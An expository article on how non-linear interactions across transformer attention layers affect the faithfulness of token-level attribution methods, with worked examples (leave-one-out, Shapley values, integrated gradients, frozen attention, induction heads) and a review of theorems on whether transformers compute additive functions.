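# Non-linear interactions across attention layers and the faithfulness of token-level attribution

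## What does it mean to give each token a share of the credit?

Token-level attribution is a family of methods for explaining a language model's output. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token-level attribution gives each input token one number for its contribution to a particular output. Software usually shows these numbers as a heat map, with high-scoring words in a stronger colour. A single number per word can't show how that word's effect on the output depends on the other words present. Such dependence is common in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, because it multiplies and rescales information from several tokens at once.

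People want such scores for practical reasons. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) mentions crediting the sources behind an answer, pruning unneeded text from a prompt and detecting some poisoning attacks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) mentions debugging and showing doctors which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Auditing a citation is harder, because a passage can agree with a claim it did not help produce. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for this by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. Across six models, the original answer came back for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could decide, which means that the model had answered from memory in those cases.

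### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every later layer reads these vectors and adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running sum at each position the residual stream. Attention layers add to it by moving information between positions, while feed-forward layers work on one position at a time.

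An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At every position, each head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors, from the residual stream. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j up to and including i, scales the results by a constant, and puts them through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each by their total. That yields positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The head then adds up the values with these weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. One fixed matrix M can stand for both the value step and the output step, so that, in the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use,

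headᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. Queries and keys make up the query-key part of the head, which settles where it "looks". M is the output-value part, which settles what the head copies from there. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the two are separable: once the weights are fixed, what position j contributes depends only on xⱼ. The weights themselves are less tidy. Softmax divides by a total, so a higher score for one position lowers the weight of all the others.

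A feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. In modern models, a layer normalisation comes before each attention and feed-forward layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and some other models skip the subtraction. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

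Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the logit can be written as a sum. Ferrando and colleagues give it one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding. These terms correspond to parts of the network. The term for a head in the tenth layer reflects information that the nine layers below have already mixed from many tokens, including through composition, where one head's output feeds another head's query, key or value. Turning the sum over components into a sum over tokens therefore requires further assumptions, and attribution methods differ mainly in which ones they make.

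### Scores from removing tokens

Measuring what a token contributes requires knowing what the model would do without it. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in the set S remain. If N is the whole input, v(N) is the actual output and v(∅) is the output with every token absent. The output may be a logit. For a whole generated response, it is often the log-probability, because the logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum. *ContextCite* (2024) defines the probability of a response as this product.

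A token can be made "absent" by deleting it, replacing it with a mask symbol, swapping its embedding for a neutral baseline, or averaging over plausible replacements. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider this often the most consequential choice in computing Shapley values, discussed below. A model that never saw such gaps in training may also respond to them in ways that reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this by training their model on masked text from the start, so that a missing token is a familiar input.

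Suppose a model scores the sentiment of the phrase "not bad", with positive numbers for praise. Let v(∅) = 0, v(not) = −1, v(bad) = −3 and v(not bad) = 2. Each word scores as negative on its own, but together they score as mild praise.

An additive attribution offers scores φᵢ that people read as adding up to the output, or to its change from a baseline. Behind it stands a very simple stand-in for the model, a surrogate that starts from a constant φ₀ and adds the score of each token present:

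g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summing over the tokens i in S

If φ₀ = v(∅) and g matches the model on the full input, the scores satisfy completeness:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅)

Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that matters most when someone uses the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium. The check is weak because it fixes the total credit but doesn't determine how to divide it among the tokens. It also guarantees nothing about g on the partial inputs in between.

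The most direct score is the leave-one-out score, the drop in the output when one token goes and the rest stay:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

For a generated response, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the same formula as the log-probability of the response under the full context minus its log-probability with a unit of context removed. In the example, "not" scores 2 − (−3) = 5 and "bad" scores 2 − (−1) = 3. These add up to 8, but the output rose by only 2 from the empty phrase, so completeness fails. Computing the scores directly takes one extra run of the model per token. Liaw and colleagues prove that, for outputs satisfying a smoothness condition they call stability, the number of runs can depend on the tolerated error rather than the prompt length.

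The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much token i changes the output at the moment it arrives. With n tokens,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens of S come before i. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, treats interchangeable tokens alike, gives zero to a token that never changes anything, and is linear in v. Exact computation takes 2ⁿ values of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical tools sample.

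Two tokens can be added in only two orders. "Not" changes the output by −1 if it is added first and by +5 if it is added second, for an average of 2. "Bad" changes it by −3 if it is added first and by +3 if it is added second, for an average of 0. The scores sum to 2, which satisfies completeness. But "bad" gets the same score as a token with no influence, even though adding it lowers the output by 3 when "not" is absent and raises it by 3 when "not" is present.

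### Scores from gradients

Removing tokens is slow, and gradients offer a cheaper route. The gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding measures how fast the output changes as one nudges that embedding. Write F for the output as a function of the embeddings x₁, …, xₙ. Gradient times input takes the dot product of each embedding with its gradient:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all tokens at once. For a linear model without a constant term, these scores sum to the output, but for a transformer this is not guaranteed in general. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that gradients identify tokens whose slight perturbation would change the prediction, but do not account for the logit itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example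 in which the score captures none of the change in output. Let f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, and f(x) = 1 for larger x. Going from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the score is also zero.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ (for text, perhaps all-zero embeddings), moves in a straight line to the real input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

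φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so they satisfy completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

The gradient methods also apply to "not bad" if each word can be partly present. Let a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let F(a, b) = −a − 3b + 6ab, which reproduces all four values. Gradient times input gives 5 and 3, the same as leave-one-out, and integrated gradients from the empty phrase give 2 and 0, the same as Shapley. The methods agree partly because F has a simple form. When the function is the smaller of two numbers x₁ and x₂, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ while Shapley splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

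The split also depends on the baseline. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate that integrated gradients give one half to each factor from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are valid, but they measure the change in the product from different starting points, and a heat-map alone does not show which starting point was used.

### What the single scores leave out

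What the scores of "not" and "bad" struggle with is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the words' separate effects do not account for. For two tokens it is

I(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

In the example, the interaction is 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6. If the separate effects of −1 and −3 just added, the phrase would score −4, but it scores 2. An interaction of zero means that the two effects add.

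Larger groups work the same way, except that one also has to take out the interactions of all the smaller groups inside them. The general formula, which *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) reviews under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform, does this by alternately adding and subtracting:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summing over all subsets T of S

For a set S of three tokens, I(S) is the value of the triple, minus the values of the three pairs, plus those of the three single tokens, minus that of the empty input. The transform loses no information, since summing I(T) over every subset T of S, including the empty set, recovers v(S) exactly. For n tokens, it has 2ⁿ terms.

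The two removal scores handle the same terms differently. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) shows that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so "not" gets −1 + 3 = 2 and "bad" gets −3 + 3 = 0. Leave-one-out gives every member the whole interaction, so "not" gets −1 + 6 = 5 and "bad" gets −3 + 6 = 3. The leave-one-out scores exceed the total by 6 because they count the interaction twice.

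The pattern occurs in trained models. Kang and colleagues gave the review "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge sentiment. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect alone, but a strongly positive effect together. The full sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96.

### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used. Better user performance doesn't show that explanations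 are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it works.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results can vary across tasks and models. Most tests of token scores intervene on the input, for instance by deleting or inserting tokens in order of their scores. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of such interventions. The scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind the model saw in training. Scores are therefore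 faithful only with respect to a particular set of interventions, and they can predict those effects accurately while still being of little use for a user's question. Abbas and colleagues used leave-one-out scores for whole passages to distinguish claims drawn from the context from claims drawn from memory, but the scores reached only 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

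Jacovi and Goldberg also identify, but do not endorse, the assumption behind heat-maps that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. They expect no method to be faithful everywhere and call for degrees of faithfulness instead. For "not bad", the degree is easy to work out. Removing "not" lowers the output by 5, removing "bad" lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 2. If the predicted drop for both words has to be the sum of their scores, the best scores are 3 for "not" and 1 for "bad". Each of the three predictions is then off by 2, and any other pair of scores makes at least one prediction worse.

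## Where do tokens interact when attention layers are stacked?

Much of a transformer's computation is additive. Multiplying vectors by fixed matrices and adding the results keeps the contributions of different tokens separate. If a network did nothing else, leave-one-out, Shapley and gradient scores would all agree, given the same baseline. "Not" can reverse the effect of "bad" only because some steps are not additive. A standard layer has five such steps: the product of queries and keys, the softmax, the product of attention weights and values, layer normalisation, and the non-linear function in the feed-forward layer.

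### Inside one layer

To update position i, a head first scores every position j it can attend to. Leaving out the scaling constant, the score is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

where the matrix W combines the query and key steps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe this score as bilinear, which means that it is linear in either vector as long as the other stays fixed. If either vector is zero, so is the score. For two different positions, the score is therefore pure interaction: neither vector has any effect on it alone.

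The softmax then divides a fixed total weight among the positions. Suppose two positions hold the same word, each with a score of 4 and a value of 1, and a third position has a score and value of 0. The head's output is 0.99. Deleting one copy shifts nearly all its weight to the other, so the output falls only to 0.98. Each copy therefore gets a leave-one-out score of about 0.01, although deleting both would reduce the output to 0. The interaction between them is −0.97, because either copy makes the other nearly redundant.

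Next, the head multiplies each weight by a value. The token at position j affects both factors, while the token at position i affects only the weights (except where the head attends to i itself). Elhage and colleagues found that in one-layer models, if a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the word "in" or "at" can change how strongly the head attends to "keep", but not what it copies from there. So a head's output contains interactions between tokens, but only of a restricted kind.

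Layer normalisation makes the effect of each contribution to the residual stream depend on the size of the rest, even if the contributions are unrelated in meaning. Suppose two contributions are at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, and each has entries that average zero. Normalisation divides by a number proportional to the length of their sum, which is 5. Up to a constant, the shorter contribution has a length of 3/3 = 1 after normalisation if it is alone, but 3/5 = 0.6 if the other is present.

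The feed-forward layer can act as a logical "and". Many models have used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two tokens each add 1 to a neuron's input and the neuron has an offset of −1.5, it outputs 0.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Since the layer works on one position at a time, attention must first bring information from both tokens to the same position. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) offers weak evidence that the need for the layer's non-linearity depends more on context than on the token at that position. In GPT-2 Medium, a gate for predicting where the non-linearity is needed scored 0.605 from context alone and 0.567 from the token embedding alone, where 0.5 is chance. Even with both, it scored only 0.609, so it did not predict much.

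### Freezing the attention weights

Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment, frozen attention, that removes several of these complications at once. The model runs once and every attention weight is saved. It then runs again with the saved weights in place of newly computed ones. In the second run, the weights aᵢⱼ in the head's sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ are constants, so the head's output is linear in the vectors xⱼ and position j contributes exactly aᵢⱼ M xⱼ. In a model with only attention layers and no layer normalisation, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

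Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, extend the idea to complete transformers with ReLU, also holding fixed the standard deviations in layer normalisation. For any given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or replaces it with zero, which is the same as multiplying by 1 or 0. They prove that every hidden state is then a sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by a matrix, plus terms for the model's bias parameters. These matrices apply only to that input, because changing a word may change the attention weights, the standard deviations and the set of active neurons.

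Yang and colleagues measured how much this leaves out by comparing the gradients that reach the input through the frozen quantities with those that reach it through everything else. The averages were 0.0006 and 10.35 for sentences from film reviews, so the frozen part looks negligible there, but they were 2.26 and 15.05 for English-to-German translation. Removing the frozen part from integrated gradients improved the scores for the two sentiment datasets, judged by how far deleting the top-scored words lowered the probability of the predicted label. It made the scores slightly worse for translation.

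It would be a mistake to conclude that the attention weights need no explanation.

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An earlier Anthropic analysis, which held attention frozen, traced this output directly to the first "Sally". This is correct, but as Kamath and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word and not another. They say this was the central part of the computation for many prompts, and they have since added a method for breaking down the attention scores.

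### Three kinds of composition

With several layers, the vectors that a later head reads already contain the output of earlier heads. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) splits the head's queries, keys and values into contributions from the embedding and the earlier components. This is possible because all three are linear in the residual stream once the normalisation is fixed. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call query-, key- and value-composition.

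In value-composition, the later head copies information that the earlier head has already moved. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token can together fetch information from two tokens back. With frozen attention, the pair behaves like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention weights and value-output matrix are the products of those of the original heads. Freezing captures the pair's effect exactly because moving information twice is still a linear operation.

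Key-composition and query-composition change where the later head looks. To see how, write the residual stream after the first layer as x + h, where x is the embedding and h is what the first layer's heads added. The score in the second layer is then

(xᵢ + hᵢ)ᵀ W (xⱼ + hⱼ) = xᵢᵀWxⱼ + xᵢᵀWhⱼ + hᵢᵀWxⱼ + hᵢᵀWhⱼ

The first term compares the two original tokens. In the second, an earlier head has changed the key, so position j can match a query because of an earlier word. In the third, an earlier head has changed the query, and in the fourth, both have changed. Since h is a weighted sum over earlier positions, a single score in layer 2 can depend on every token up to position i. Freezing attention treats all four terms together as one constant.

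Elhage and colleagues tested how much value-composition mattered in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. They ran the model repeatedly with its attention weights fixed, each time limiting how many heads in a row could pass on information, and recorded the loss. Paths through two heads, called virtual heads, had only a small effect on the loss, though they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. The test could not measure the effect of key- or query-composition because it held the attention weights fixed.

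A more recent experiment removed the earlier heads' output from the values of deep layers entirely. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models in which the last four layers computed their values from the original token embedding, while queries and keys still came from the full residual stream. The loss fell from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte, and adding the usual values back didn't lower it further. Reusing the first layer's values in all twelve layers raised the loss to 0.872. A version that looked up each token's values in a table also did better than standard attention at 780 million parameters.

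The result shows that a model can work well when its deep heads copy only information about individual tokens and context affects only which positions they attend to. It does not show that ordinary models make little use of value-composition in their last layers, because the models tested had learned to work without it there. Freezing attention would show very clearly what heads that copy only token information are copying, but not how context affects where they attend.

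### A two-layer example

The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied used key-composition mainly to build induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by raising the probability of B after "A B … A". An invented model with three positions can show how this affects token scores.

The input is A, B, A, and the output is the logit for B as the next token. In layer 1, a head copies information from position 1 to position 2 and so tags position 2 with "preceded by A". In layer 2, a head at position 3 gives position 2 a score of 4 if both the tag and the final A are present, and 0 otherwise. It always scores the other two positions at 0. The logit is 10 times the attention on B. With all three tokens present, that is

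10 · e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2) = 9.65

Masking replaces a token with a neutral one that has zero value but still occupies its position. If either A token is masked, all three scores are 0, so B gets a third of the attention and the logit is 3.33. If B is masked, there is nothing to copy, so the logit is 0.

Frozen attention assigns all 9.65 to B and 0 to each A. Leave-one-out assigns 9.65 to B and 6.31 to each A. The Shapley values are 5.44 for B and 2.10 for each A. The table compares the actual drop in the logit with the drop predicted by summing the masked tokens' scores.

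| Masked tokens | Actual drop | Frozen attention | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9.65 | 9.65 | 9.65 | 5.44 |
| One A | 6.31 | 0 | 6.31 | 2.10 |
| Both As | 6.31 | 0 | 12.63 | 4.21 |
| B and one A | 9.65 | 9.65 | 15.96 | 7.54 |
| All three | 9.65 | 9.65 | 22.27 | 9.65 |

Frozen attention correctly attributes everything the last head copied into the logit to B, and its scores correctly predict the effect of every masking that includes B. But someone who read the scores as a list of words that mattered would conclude that both As could be removed without changing the logit. In fact, removing either one lowers the logit by about two thirds.

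Leave-one-out scores are correct for each single removal by construction, but they don't capture the dependence between the two As, so they count the same loss twice when both are removed. The scores sum to 22.27, while the output is 9.65. Shapley values sum to the output and give the As some credit, but they underestimate all the other drops in the table. Each Shapley value averages a token's effect over the orders in which the tokens can be added, and the effect of an A is 0 in most orders and 6.31 in the rest.

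Two terms describe the logit exactly: 3.33 if B is present, and another 6.31 if all three tokens are present. The second term is the three-way interaction. Every two-way interaction is zero, so adding scores for pairs of tokens would not help. The 3.33 is partly an artefact of the example, because real induction heads usually have another position to attend to. Elhage and colleagues observed that when these heads find no match, they attend to the first token and have no effect. Suppose the invented model has an extra resting position with zero value and an attention score of 4, and a match now scores 8. The logit is then 9.81 with both As and 0.17 if either A is missing, so nearly all of the 9.81 comes from the three-way interaction.

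The example also gives a reason to be careful in interpreting the small gradients that Yang and colleagues measured. If each token in the original example can be partly present, so that the match score is 4 times the product of the amounts of the two As, gradient times input gives each A only 1.36, although masking it lowers the output by 6.31. The gradient is small because the softmax is close to its maximum, where a small change in the score hardly affects the weight. With a match score of 8 and no resting position, masking an A would lower the output more (by 6.66), and its gradient score would be even smaller (0.05). A tiny gradient through the attention scores is therefore expected both when the scores don't matter and when they have a large effect but the softmax is saturated.

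### How many tokens can interact

Could one layer have done the same job? The question is easiest to answer without the softmax, layer normalisation and feed-forward layers. A head then computes

headᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢᵀ W xⱼ) M xⱼ

This is a cubic polynomial, since each term multiplies one entry of xᵢ by two entries of xⱼ. Researchers call this variant lightning self-attention. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) explains that each term involves the position being updated and at most one other. Such a layer can therefore produce interactions between two tokens, but never among three.

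A second layer applies a cubic function to the cubic output of the first, which gives a polynomial of degree 9. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) notes that L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 3ᴸ. In the paper's expanded formula, one term can contain at most (3ᴸ + 1)/2 different tokens. This limit is 2 tokens for one layer, 5 for two, 14 for three and 265,721 for twelve, which is more than most prompts contain.

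These are upper limits, and a high degree doesn't make the corresponding terms large. The architecture also rules out many terms. Alexandr and colleagues calculate that, for a long sequence of t tokens, one layer can produce only about 3/t of all possible cubic terms.

The count doesn't apply literally to real attention, which has a softmax. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025), which uses polynomial degree to measure how many tokens take part in an interaction, notes that one can write the softmax as a polynomial of infinite degree. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves that a softmax attention layer can match a finite polynomial on an open region of inputs only if the layer is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. The softmax's shared denominator lets a single layer produce interactions among three or more tokens. But the score of B can depend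 on the word before B only if an earlier layer has put information about that word into B's position.

### What a position contains after many layers

In the example, position 2 holds B and a trace of A. Such traces accumulate over many layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) measured this in BERT, an early transformer with twelve layers, by taking the gradient of each hidden state with respect to every input token and calculating each token's share of the total. The token at the hidden state's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

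Yet a learned linear map, followed by a search for the nearest token in the same input, recovered 93% of the original tokens from the last layer. A hidden state can therefore get most of its content from other tokens and still be traced back to the token it started from.

Later work on larger models found that the amount of mixing depends heavily on the first token. Many heads place most of their attention there, a pattern called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token for a typical prompt. They also changed a single word in the input of Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. It spread much further when they removed the special token at the start. Their bound on this spread multiplies attention weights along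 the paths between tokens and leaves out derivatives through the softmax, so it too treats attention as frozen. In the experiment, the attention weights could change along with the word.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to predict the current and neighbouring tokens from hidden states in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the current token. They suspect that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole, so that the hidden state at "Wars" represents *Star Wars*.

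This is compatible with a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), because a state can be unique to a prompt even if a linear classifier can't read the words from it. The paper proves that, for models with smooth activation functions and randomly initialised weights, different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at the last token. Billions of comparisons in six language models found no two prompts with the same state. To recover a text, the paper's algorithm needs the hidden states at all positions, and it tries candidate tokens until the model reproduces each state.

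Information about the words does not disappear in deep layers, but a token score for position 2 in a deep layer applies to whatever that position has come to contain, which may include a good deal of information from position 1. The shares that Brunner and colleagues measured do not settle how to assign credit to the original tokens, because the tag "preceded by A" could be a small part of the vector at position 2 and still determine where the next head attends.

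## Do theorems show that one score per token cannot work?

Existing theorems show that token scores fail at particular tasks under particular assumptions, but none shows that they are useless for transformers in general.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, make the claim that is most specific to transformers. They prove that a simplified transformer cannot compute an additive function of its tokens, meaning one of the form

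F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

where b is a constant and wᵢ(t) is the weight of token t at position i. They conclude that additive scores cannot accurately predict how a transformer's output changes when tokens disappear from its input.

### Repeating one word

The proof compares inputs made of one repeated word. Suppose "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 at every position. An additive model then outputs b + 1.5 for one copy, b + 3 for two and b + 4.5 for three.

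A one-layer transformer without position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's place in the text, gives the same output for any number k of copies. All copies have the same query, key and value, so their attention scores are equal and the softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k. The head adds up k identical value vectors, each multiplied by 1/k, which gives the same vector as a single copy would. The embedding at the position where the model's answer is read is also the same for any k, and the output is a fixed function of these two vectors. Adding more heads doesn't change the result, since each head computes the same kind of average.

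It follows that no setting of the weights makes this transformer equal to an additive function on all inputs up to a given length, unless the function ignores every token after the first (Proposition 4.1 of the paper). Corollary 4.3 extends the result to any number of layers. After the first layer, all k positions hold the same vector, and that vector doesn't depend on k. The second layer therefore receives k identical vectors, as the first did, and so does every later layer.

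*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) makes a similar argument about counting. Without position embeddings or a causal mask (the rule that tokens can only attend to earlier ones), softmax attention preserves the proportion of ones in a string but not their total number. It therefore represents "10" and "1100" identically.

### What the proof leaves out

Real transformers do have information about position. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that this could let a model tell short inputs from long ones, but they doubt that a network of realistic size could use it. The feed-forward layer would have to undo the softmax for every possible input, and there are exponentially more of these than it can memorise.

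That argument is too pessimistic, because the layer doesn't have to memorise inputs one by one. Let a head attend equally to all n tokens and copy two numbers from each, its weight w(tᵢ) and its position i. The head outputs the average weight m and the average position (n + 1)/2, which reveals n. The sum of the weights is n·m. If m lies between −B and B and no input is longer than C tokens, a feed-forward layer with ReLU can compute this product exactly:

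n·m = Σ [ReLU(m + 2B(n − k) + B) − ReLU(2B(n − k) + B)], summing over k from 1 to C

Each bracket equals m when k is at most n and 0 otherwise, so the sum contains m exactly n times. This takes 2C neurons. For the context length of 1,024 that Leemann and colleagues use in their argument, that is 2,048 neurons, and they give BERT's feed-forward layer 3,072. (Like their proof, the construction ignores layer normalisation.)

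A fixed start token would also be enough. Many models put a special token at the beginning of every input, so they never receive an input that contains only "perfect". Leemann and colleagues' proof still relies on such inputs because their analysis treats the start token as an ordinary token.

To see what changes, give the start token a value of 0 and an attention score of c, and give every other token a score of 0. With n other tokens, the head outputs

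Σ w(tᵢ) / (eᶜ + n)

For n copies of "perfect" and c = 0, this is 0.75, 1, 1.125 and so on, so the output depends on the length. For large c, the output is nearly additive. The output matrix can multiply it by eᶜ, which gives the exact sum times eᶜ/(eᶜ + n), the start token's share of the attention. With c = 10 and 200 tokens, this factor is 0.991, so the result is within 1% of the true sum. The attention sinks described earlier make this case relevant to real models, although they don't show that any head computes sums.

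Research on counting supports the idea that a start token makes the difference. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) prove in *Counting in Small Transformers* that one layer with a softmax and a start token, but no position embeddings, can count how often each token occurs. One of their trained models did so with 99.9% accuracy for sequences of ten tokens. Without a start token, the softmax models approached 100% accuracy only when the feed-forward layer had more neurons than there were different tokens. In *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), attention to the start of the sequence gives position i the number 1/(i + 1), from which later layers can compute the position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a decoder without position embeddings can recover absolute positions in its first layer. Leemann and colleagues' argument implies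 that this is impossible for a sequence of identical tokens, and so must rely on a distinct token at the start.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that recovering a count from a softmax share requires computing 1/x, and that a ReLU layer needs a number of neurons proportional to the context length to do this precisely enough. A dominant start token avoids most of this computation, but its attention score has to grow with the logarithm of the context length. Yehudai and colleagues warn that a similar requirement in their own construction makes training harder and causes numerical precision problems. A transformer can therefore represent a sum, but it may not learn to do so in training.

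### Fitting one input instead of all of them

The theorem also rules out only an exact match on every possible input, whereas the scores in a heat-map of a film review only have to describe the model on that review and on versions of it with words missing. The contradiction in the proof arises only if a word in the review occurs more than once.

Whether the output is additive also depends on what "missing" means. Deleting a word shortens the text and redistributes its attention weight among the remaining words. Masking can instead replace the word with a neutral token that has a value of zero and the same attention score. The head that attends equally to N tokens then still gives each a weight of 1/N, so its output is exactly additive in the remaining words.

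*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats attribution as local function approximation. Each method fits a simple function to the model near one input, and the methods differ in what they fit and which inputs count as near. The paper proves a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function of the chosen type can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of the input, there is another where its error is at least d. The proof constructs this second neighbourhood as the straight line from the original input to the one where the explanation does worst. An additive explanation of a non-additive model must therefore be inaccurate somewhere, but the theorem doesn't establish whether this happens after deleting two words or only on a completely different text.

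### What trained models learned

Leemann and colleagues also tested whether transformers learn additive rules in practice. They generated texts from ten words, with weights from −1.5 for "worst" to 1.5 for "perfect". The weights in a text added up to its log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a positive label to that of a negative one. They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts, with position embeddings, and then tested them on texts that only repeated "perfect". Each extra copy should raise the output by 1.5. The transformers' outputs hardly changed, however many layers they had, while simple fully connected networks matched the expected increase quite well.

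This is a severe test, because only one word in twenty in the training texts was "perfect" and the models had almost never seen ten in a row. Linear formulas did much better on ordinary texts from the same generator. Across twelve versions of the three models, the mean squared error of the best linear fit to the model's output was between 0.20 and 0.51. Judging by the word frequencies and weights, the true log odds have a variance of about 5.6. If the models' outputs varied about as much, a linear formula captured at least 90% of the variation.

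Short inputs show more clearly what the models do instead of adding. A four-layer BERT scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6, and "worst worst" at −2.5. An additive function that fits these four scores must give the second word a weight of about zero, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". The actual score was 0.0, close to the average of the two words' scores. Even with position embeddings and a start token, this model learned something much closer to averaging than adding.

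### A value and an importance

The remedy that Leemann and colleagues propose is to build the averaging into the explanation. Their surrogate, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model or SLALOM, gives each token two numbers. The value v is the output for the token alone, and the importance s determines how much the token counts when others are present:

F(t) = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

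Adding the same number to every importance changes nothing, so the paper fixes their sum, for example at zero. A word such as "the" can have a positive value but a very low importance. It then makes the output positive when alone but has little effect in a sentence.

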